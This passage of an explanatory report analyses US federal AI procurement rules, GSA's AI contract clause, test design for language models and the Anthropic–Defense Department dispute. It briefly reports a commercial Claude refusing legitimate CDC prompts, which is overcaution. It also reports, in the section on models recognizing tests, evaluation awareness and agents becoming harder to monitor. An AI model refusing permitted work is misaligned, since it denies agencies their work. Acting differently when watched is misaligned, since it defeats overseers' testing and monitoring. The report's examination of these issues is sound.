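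Vendors in the identity card program could also repair a product and try again, often within months. That gave companies such as Dermalog and Hisign a reason to fix software that had failed.

A fixed limit gives a vendor little reason to keep improving once it passes, as Griaule's five years near 2 percent suggest. Dividing work among vendors by performance, as Aadhaar reportedly did, rewards improvement for as long as the contract lasts. This costs more because the buyer has to pay for several systems and keep measuring them, so it suits a national identity database better than a city police department.

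## What must vendors prove under current US federal rules on buying AI?

Agencies can buy fingerprint software for the federal identity card only if its error rates stay under fixed limits. The general federal rules on buying AI set no such limits. They require agencies to test products, monitor them and collect documents about them. But each agency decides which results are good enough, so a vendor may face a lot of testing without having to reach any particular score.

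Most of these rules are memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which bind agencies but not companies. A vendor has to comply only if an agency writes the requirements into a solicitation or contract. If the agency leaves out a requirement, it may have to negotiate for it after the award, when the vendor has less reason to agree.

### Testing before and after award

In 2024, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-24-18 to plan for the risks of AI from the start of a purchase. The Trump administration replaced it on April 3, 2025 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. President Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation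 did not undo what agencies had done under the order.

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. Before choosing a vendor, agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". They should also ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use. The testing duty is weakest for agencies without test data or technical staff, because they could argue that testing wasn't practicable.

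The duties after award are firmer. The contract must let the agency regularly evaluate the system's performance and risks, for example every quarter. When the agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose the data. The data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to what the system handles in use. NIST's hidden photographs, by contrast, may be very different from an agency's own.

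The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to complete the evaluation. The agency may let the vendor run the tests, but it must watch closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. The contract must also describe the vendor's own testing procedures and can't stop the agency from sharing the results internally. Together these terms amount to an audit clause, but they don't protect publication of the results, so a vendor could still ask the agency to keep a poor result from the public.

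Several of the strongest conditions are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before release, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. These terms would suit products like the Virginia State Police's face recognition software, whose algorithm changed during routine maintenance. OMB also strongly encourages performance-based methods such as quality assurance surveillance plans. The FBI had no such plan for its order with Idemia. Agencies need only consider asking for notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

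M-25-22 is also meant to make agencies less dependent on their vendors. Contracts must now include terms that limit the cost of changing vendors, such as help with the handover, portable data and models, or rights to code written under the contract. These terms would not have given the FBI the code that Idemia already owned, but they could make the next vendor easier to replace.

The memorandum doesn't cover the intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of a national security system, most AI bought for research, or AI that a contractor happens to use in its own work. It also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests spellings, but probably not a word processor that an agency buys mainly for its AI features. Officials will find this distinction harder to make as vendors add AI to ordinary office software.

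### Stricter duties for high-impact AI

OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), imposes further duties on agencies that use high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that many uses qualify, including biometric identification by law enforcement, searches for one face among many in public places, decisions on benefit eligibility, and detection of benefit fraud. An official who decides that one of these uses does not qualify must explain why in writing.

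The two memoranda define high-impact AI slightly differently. M-25-21 requires only that the AI be a principal basis for a decision, but a footnote in M-25-22 says "the primary basis." A fraud score that counts as much as an official's own review could meet the first definition but not the second. The footnote cites M-25-21 for the definition, so the broader one should apply, but a buyer who reads only M-25-22 might miss some uses.

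Human review, on which the FBI and the UK police relied to catch false positives, does not exempt a system. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The memorandum treats oversight as one of seven minimum practices, and agencies need the other six as well:

- testing before use, in a way that reflects expected results in the real world
- a written impact assessment
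- monitoring after the system goes into use
- training for the people who operate it
- human review and a chance to appeal for people affected, when appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

The impact assessment will affect vendors most, because it requires information that often only they have. The agency must summarize the data used to design, train and test the system, and judge whether the data suit its purpose. The assessment must also state the expected benefit, using specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and cover possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who had no part in development then reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk, which puts on record who decided that the test results were good enough.

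An agency that can't see a product's code or model can test it by querying the service, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Under M-25-22, the vendor should not have access to the agency's test data, which makes the second method hard to justify. An agency that has to use it could at least send each data set only once, so that the vendor can't tune the product to the test data.

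Neither memorandum sets a numeric accuracy requirement. An agency must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but OMB lets the agency choose the level. OMB also sets no limit on differences in error rates between demographic groups. When applicable, the assessment must describe what the data contain about groups that federal law protects from discrimination, and the agency must look for effects that may violate civil rights laws.

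This flexibility is defensible because no single percentage could sensibly apply to a translation tool, a fraud detector and a door camera. But the Federation of American Scientists argues that the 2025 guidance, which gives agencies more discretion, makes consistent implementation harder because each agency has to build its own oversight system. Two agencies could test the same product, get the same result and reach opposite decisions while both fully complying with the rules.

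### What an agency would ask about a benefits tool

Suppose an agency wants software to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent, and each flag delays payment until an employee investigates. OMB presumes that such a tool is high-impact. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, the agency would need the following.

| Stage | What the agency needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a vendor | A test of each product on offer | Required as far as practicable |
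| Choosing a vendor | Facts about training data and known limits, for the impact assessment | OMB says agencies should ask |
| In the contract | The right to test regularly with the agency's own data | Required |
| In the contract | A description of the vendor's own tests | Required |
| In the contract | A ban on training commercial AI with nonpublic claims data unless the agency consents | Required |
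| In the contract | Protection against dependence on one vendor | Required |
| In the contract | A performance standard for each new version | Encouraged |
| Before use | A realistic test and a signed impact assessment | Required |
| In use | Monitoring, trained staff and human review | Required |

An agency could do all this and still buy a poor product. In an invented example, an agency tests two tools on 20,000 past claims, of which 400 were fraudulent. The last column shows a useless tool that never flags anything.

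| Result | Tool A | Tool B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged, of 400 | 360 | 300 | 0 |
| Honest claims flagged, of 19,600 | 980 | 196 | 0 |
| Share of flags on honest claims | 73% | 40% | No flags |
| Share of all claims judged correctly | 94.9% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The rules allow the agency to choose either real tool. Tool A finds 60 more fraudulent claims than tool B but delays payment to 784 more honest people. If the agency adds its own requirement that a tool classify at least 98 percent of claims correctly, tool A fails, while tool B and the tool that finds no fraud both pass. As with face recognition, the agency would need to limit both kinds of error, missed fraud and honest claims flagged as fraud.

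The agency also has to know which past claims were fraudulent. If its investigators looked only at claims they already suspected, some fraudulent claims will be labeled honest in the test data, and a tool that flags them will seem to make mistakes. Investigating a random sample of claims would give a better test, though it would take staff time. OMB asks for realistic data but sets no rule for how an agency should establish the right answers.

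### Documents about language models

A third memorandum covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

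In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry out the order. Every language model solicitation issued after December 11, 2025 must include terms on the two principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter to its buyers in May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

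M-26-04 sets a "minimum threshold", but it is a list of documents and contacts that the agency must request, with no score attached:

- the developer's policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built and tested the product
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

A general email inbox satisfies the last item. A model card often includes scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, but the vendor doesn't have to reach any particular score. A large developer that already publishes these documents could meet the minimum with almost no new work.

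An agency may ask for more if it thinks the intended use warrants it, as it might for a public chatbot. It can request the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy, and details of the instructions and filters that shape the model's answers. It can also ask about changes the vendor made to comply with foreign rules. But where practicable, agencies should avoid requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output.

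A critique published by Lawfare says M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts a "free pass". The first point is fair as far as M-26-04 goes, and because neutrality in a language model is hard to measure, an agency would find it hard to contradict a vendor's own assessment. However, agencies can also use their testing rights under M-25-22. The second point is a little too strong, because agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. Still, a long contract with no such option could run for years without the new terms.

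Under the memorandum, agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment. This term supports ending the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It could also help in a False Claims Act case, unless the agency knew about the violation and kept paying in full.

M-26-04 exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo to those systems where practicable. It also exempts models that an agency gets under a free open-source license, but the agency should check them before use. Agencies decide whether to apply the requirements to AI other than language models. A vendor of face recognition or conventional fraud detection software may therefore never have to supply these documents.

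### GSA's draft contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) went further than OMB by drafting terms that would bind vendors directly. GSA negotiates the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which other agencies order. On March 6, 2026, it released a draft clause, numbered 552.239-7001. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA planned to add the clause to all new and existing Schedule contracts in their next mass update, Refresh 31. The clause could then have reached AI vendors across the federal market without each agency having to write its own.

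The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government test a vendor's AI at any time with the government's own benchmarks. The tests could have covered truthfulness, bias, safety and anything else the government chose. They would have run on the system as government employees used it, unlike NIST's face tests. The vendor would also have had to supply tools that let the government automate the tests.

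Under the draft, the government could keep its test questions, data and methods secret, and it had no duty to share the results. Secrecy makes it harder for a vendor to tune its product to the test, but also harder to show that a test was unfair or contained mistakes. The draft set no passing score. It let the government suspend use of a system until the vendor had fixed "performance issues", a term it did not define.

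The draft required vendors to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and to give daily updates until they resolved the problem. It used the definition of an incident in federal information security law, so the requirement was aimed at events such as data breaches. Vendors would not ordinarily have had to report that a chatbot gave thousands of people wrong advice about their benefits.

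A different provision required vendors to report, within seven days, any change that materially increased bias or weakened safety restrictions, performance or truthfulness. Vendors also had to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a new model at least 30 days (for a major version) or 15 days (for a minor one) before withdrawing the old one. That would give an agency time to rerun its tests.

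Within 30 days of award, vendors had to disclose all AI systems they used to perform the contract. They also had to say whether anyone had modified those systems to comply with foreign or commercial rules. On request, they had to provide documents on known biases, limitations and performance, including whatever the agency needed for its impact assessment.

AI companies usually sell under standard terms they write themselves. GSA's draft AI clause would override those terms wherever the two conflicted, and it would also bar refusals based on a vendor's own usage policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* linked the draft's timing to the government's public break with the AI company Anthropic.

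### How the objections changed the clause

GSA had allowed two weeks for comments on a nine-page draft that covered every kind of AI. Later that month it extended the deadline to April 3 and dropped the clause from Refresh 31, planning to consider it for Refresh 32, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In a June notice, GSA (2026) published a new version and asked for comments again before deciding how to proceed.

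The June version was much narrower, covering only language models that process government data and exempting models embedded in common commercial products. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes several other concessions. GSA replaced a ban on foreign AI with a duty to use American models as much as possible. Vendors no longer had to reveal trade secrets, and the government had to give them written notice and a chance to fix a violation before it could charge them for shutting a system down. Even so, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) wrote in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new version would impose substantial obligations on contractors that process government data with language models.

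Companies still objected. PSC (2026), a trade group for federal contractors, welcomed the narrower license and stronger protection of vendors' property but asked GSA to phase the clause in. It also argued that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not realistically meet the duties that main contractors would have to pass on to them. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, wanted a wider exception for commercial products and a clause limited to developers of language models. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause.

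The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other civil society groups wrote to GSA about the unbiased AI principles, among other key concerns. They feared that officials could use vague rules on ideology to put political pressure on vendors. In this case, the groups and technology companies both asked for fewer conditions, though for different reasons.

GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) describe the changes. Like the March draft, the final clause lets the government run its own automated tests.

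| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Products with a language model as a material feature that handle government data |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Vendor ensures that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
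| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs | No cap | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |

The final duty on truthfulness concerns effort rather than results, so a vendor that tried reasonably hard could comply even if its model often gave wrong answers. But the government can now suspend the model at any time, because the final version drops the earlier wording about performance issues. An agency can therefore stop using a model without proving that it missed a required score, although an agency that depends on the model will be reluctant to suspend it.

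The final clause sets its own 72-hour deadline for vendors to report material violations of the clause to the contracting officer, Wiley notes. Vendors still have seven days to report changes that make a model materially worse. The clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, but it no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

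Reactions were mostly relieved. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the final version "a significant improvement" but thought officials could still use the duty of objectivity to coerce vendors. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but objected that nobody knew what the clause meant by that phrase. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies from selling to the government.

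### The clause in late 2026

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. They can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled it for Refresh 34 of the Schedule on November 6, three updates later than first planned. As of late November, formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, was still to come, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

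By early December, contracts with the clause were at most about ten weeks old, too new to expect much effect on products. The larger effect so far has been vendors' influence on the clause. Between March and September, GSA dropped the ban on foreign AI, capped vendors' liability and removed most of the wording on unbiased AI principles. It conceded much less on testing, perhaps because a test without a required score places little burden on vendors.

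Because the final clause covers only language models, it does not give agencies the right to run their own benchmarks on face recognition or fraud detection software bought through GSA, as the March draft would have. Buyers of those products must instead get that right from the terms that M-25-22 requires each agency to write. The final clause therefore adds little for some of the AI that can do the most direct harm to individuals.

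The clause could also influence private buyers. Zava, a blogger who writes about technology management, recommended copying the clause's combination of notice, early access to a new model and tests by the buyer. If many companies did so, these terms could become a de facto standard for the wider market. But one blogger's advice only suggests that the terms may be useful outside government, and few private customers have GSA's bargaining power.

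### How outsiders can check high-impact AI

Under M-25-21, agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact AI met the minimum practices, and they must safely stop using any that does not. Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. They must also publish a summary of each waiver, and of each decision that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish test results or impact assessments, so the public may learn that an agency tested a product but not how well it performed.

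Mobile Fortify is the face recognition app that federal immigration agents use, and the Department of Homeland Security plans to issue it to some local police. OMB presumes that biometric identification in law enforcement is high-impact when an agency relies on it as a principal basis for a decision. If the immigration agency uses the app this way, it should have a realistic test, a signed impact assessment, a monitoring plan and training for its agents. People affected should be able to get a timely human review, when appropriate.

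The agency could avoid some or all of these duties by deciding in writing that the app's results are not a principal basis for what agents do, for example because they always rely mainly on other evidence. Its chief AI officer could also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but would have to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.

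The agency could also call the app a pilot. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer approves them, and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. An app that local police also use would be hard to describe as limited, and someone an officer stops in the street may have little real choice about being scanned.

In each case, the deciding official works for the agency that wants to use the product. OMB can review the decision, and journalists and lawmakers can use a public summary to challenge it. If a test goes badly, M-25-21 requires the agency to stop using the AI or reduce the risk, but the vendor owes a repair or refund only if the contract sets a standard that the product failed to meet.

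## Can contract terms govern the conduct of general-purpose AI models?

GSA's final clause lets agencies run their own tests on a language model but does not require a particular score. A required score would be hard to set because an agency may use the same model to summarize case files, draft letters and write code, and a model that does one of these well may do another badly. Face recognition software, by contrast, does one job, and specialists agree on what counts as a miss or a false positive.

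Even for a single task, people may disagree about what counts as an error. A summary can mislead by omitting a crucial fact even if every sentence in it is true, and two experienced caseworkers may not agree on which fact is crucial. So the buyer has to write its own definition of an error before anyone can count them.

As with face recognition, a score applies to only one version, and the vendor of an online service can replace a model without changing the product's name. An agency can avoid this by running a fixed copy, as the Defense Department does with Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot update a copy of Claude that is already running on the department's systems. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department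 and its cloud providers test before approving.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and if that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, the model may score well by reproducing the answers. NIST avoids this problem in its face recognition tests by never releasing the photographs. An agency can keep its questions secret too, but if it tests a model through the vendor's online service, the vendor receives the questions. The contract should then forbid the vendor to keep the questions or train on them, and a cautious agency would still write new ones for the next test.

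### Models that recognize a test

A language model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. In 96 percent of runs in one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

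A model can consider that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic's audit used tools that read its models' internal states to examine whether awareness of a test affected what they did. Investigators linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic did not report how strongly the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, a buyer can't tell how much better a model looks in a test than it will be in use.

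An agency that doubts its tests could rely more on monitoring after the purchase, but AISI found that this is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) studied agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Another language model usually monitors an agent by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. The researchers found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch bad behavior were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, and mentions an incident during the institute's own testing.

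These findings matter most for agents and for tests of how a model behaves when it could do harm. They matter less for a narrow task such as summarizing, where a test file can look exactly like an ordinary one. The agency can remove any difference between test files and ordinary ones by checking a random sample of the summaries its staff have already used.

### A requirement for one narrow task

Suppose an agency that hears appeals against benefit decisions wants a model to summarize each case file for the official hearing the appeal. The contract could require that no more than 2 percent of summaries contain a serious error. It would define a serious error as a statement the file doesn't support, or the omission of anything on a fixed list, such as the decision under appeal, the filing deadline or the medical evidence.

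The definition has to include both unsupported statements and omissions. A vendor could pass with short, vague summaries if only unsupported statements counted, or with summaries almost as long as the files if only omissions counted. The contract should therefore also set a maximum length.

For the acceptance test, the agency randomly picks closed files that the vendor has never seen. Two trained reviewers compare each summary with the full file, and a third settles their disagreements. The agency needs to check enough files that a poor model is unlikely to pass by luck. In each test in this table, a model with a true error rate of 2 percent, exactly at the limit, has less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

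| Files tested | Serious errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 2% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 4.9% | 22% | 47% |
| 500 | 4 | 2.8% | 44% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 3.8% | 79% | over 99% |

The smallest test protects the agency but is hard on vendors, because a model that makes half as many errors as the contract allows would fail it more than three times in four. The largest test is much fairer, but if each reviewer needs half an hour per file, it takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. The agency would have to repeat at least some of this work for each new version of the model.

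As with Virginia's 98 percent requirement, a good overall result can hide a high error rate in a smaller group. If a tenth of the files are in Spanish, for example, the agency should test a separate sample of those.

An accuracy requirement for summaries of appeals is about as precise as the better requirements for face recognition. But it covers only one task, and staff can start using the same model for another without a new purchase. If they use the model to draft decisions on the appeals, its score on summaries gives little indication of how well it will do.

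### Federal help for buyers

Few agencies have the staff to design such a test from scratch. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is supposed to help them. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to publish guidelines that agencies can use to run their own evaluations of AI systems.

In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with GSA to support USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out AI models and get help buying them. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two will develop ways to measure a model's performance and security in agencies' everyday work. They also plan guidelines for assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA adds that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks.

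CAISI could eventually do for language models some of what NIST has done for face recognition, by giving buyers a common test that vendors don't control. So far the agreement is mostly a plan. NIST's announcement sets no minimum score and does not promise to publish results under vendors' names, the practice that made the face tests so useful in contracts. GSA also plans to charge for USAi, which began as a free site, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. A fee could discourage the small agencies that most need help with testing.

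CAISI may also have a new name. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) referred to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same center.

### Measuring political neutrality

OMB's unbiased AI principles also require federal buyers to ask for political neutrality, which is harder to measure than the accuracy of a summary. One method is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people and see where its answers place it, but the results can be unstable. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers changed depending on whether and how they were made to choose from the listed options, and on how the statements were worded. The answers also changed when the models could reply in their own words, as they normally do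 for users.

Another method is to send the model matched requests from opposite political sides and compare the responses. For example, a tester may ask for an essay defending one party's health policy, then one defending the other's. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025 that also measured how often models refused requests and how often they mentioned opposing views. Two versions of Claude scored almost the same on equal treatment, but one mentioned opposing views much more often. A buyer could therefore judge them equally neutral or not, depending on the measure it chose.

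A model that refused every political request would get a perfect score on a test based only on equal treatment, even though it would be useless to an agency that needs a plain explanation of a controversial bill. Counting refusals solves this problem, but the test still depends on judging whether two essays are equally good, and the judge is often another language model that may be biased itself. A contract that required a neutrality score would have to specify the questions, the format of the answers and the grader. Otherwise the vendor and the agency could each run a reasonable test and get different results.

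### The dispute over "any lawful use"

A buyer may care less about a model's score than about which uses the vendor allows. Vendors set limits on use in a usage policy, which customers accept as part of the contract. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic remove two such limits.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was already looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding on each strike.

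In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

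On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The same day, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, the agencies' testing platform, for reasons unrelated to Claude's performance. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Two days later, the department told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

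### Each side's case

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He told the department that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and that he was not second-guessing military expertise. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

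The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

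Officials also had practical concerns. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The delay from such a call could get people killed in combat. Michael also feared that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of the model.

The government also pointed to an incident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The incident supports the government's concern, because a vendor's safeguards interfered with legitimate public work. But Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record indicates that the agency was unhappy with the result.

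Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model running on the department's systems. Like a buyer without an audit clause, it had to trust the other side to keep to the contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two different laws, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions.

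| | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military supply chains | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. Lin noted in her order that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She also quoted an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. She struck down the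 designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors.

The appeals court gave the department far more deference. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude in its systems as a security risk covered by the law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft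 Henderson dissented.

The judges also disagreed about how much testing can reveal. Lin said the department could test each new model before using it, and the record did not explain why those tests would miss hidden faults. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. AISI's findings partly support the appeals judges' concern, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in use. But advanced language models in general have this problem, so it is a poor reason to exclude only one vendor.

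On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors.

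### How buyers can remove a vendor's limits

The department had persuaded Anthropic to loosen its limits considerably before making any threats. Anthropic wrote a less restrictive policy for military customers and then offered to drop most of the remaining limits. It made these concessions through ordinary negotiation with a large customer, and no court has questioned them.

The designation put far more money at stake. Anthropic told the court that if the designation took full effect, revenue from defense contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and it could lose several billion dollars in 2026. A competitor that watched the dispute might well accept "any lawful use" without arguing, to avoid a similar loss.

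The two rulings disagree about how far the government may punish a vendor that refuses, but both leave the department free to buy from someone else. Lin wrote that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, and in 2026 the department reached an agreement with eight AI vendors for classified work. If enough vendors accept the term, one company's refusal changes who supplies the model but has little effect on how the military uses it. GSA's March draft clause would have brought a similar condition to civilian agencies by barring refusals based on a vendor's own usage policies.

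The government has a strong argument about who should decide on military operations. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a vendor's policy can change with its owners. The argument is weaker on reliability, because a model can perform a lawful task badly. Anthropic's policy was partly a warning about uses Claude was not ready for, and an "any lawful use" term removes that warning from the contract. The department can reply that its own tests are the right way to find out what a model can safely do. In that case, its own rules could set a required test result for each dangerous use, much as the invented agency did for summaries.

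### State conditions and separate versions

State governments can use their purchasing power to ask for AI safeguards. California, for example, has moved toward asking its AI vendors to attest to theirs. An attestation is a vendor's own declaration, so its value depends on how specific it is and whether the state checks it. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is so vague that it would be almost impossible to break, but if a vendor states that its model refuses at least 99 percent of a defined set of requests for help with identity theft, the state can test the claim and hold the vendor to it.

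A vendor that faces opposite demands from two governments can sell each a different version of its model. Anthropic already makes Claude Gov for national security customers. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see, and it has no means of intervening. Separate versions let each government get the terms it wants, but a safeguard one government demands may never reach another government's users.

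## Can purchasing conditions stand in for regulation?

The Defense Department and Anthropic were fighting over contract terms rather than a statute on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Legal scholars had argued for years about whether governments should settle such questions when they buy AI. Some see purchasing as a quick way to set rules that legislatures haven't written. Others think it leaves public decisions to vendors and to officials who are poorly placed to make them. Research on US cities also points to the more basic problem that much of the AI they use bypasses the stage at which a buyer could set conditions.

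### The case for governing by contract

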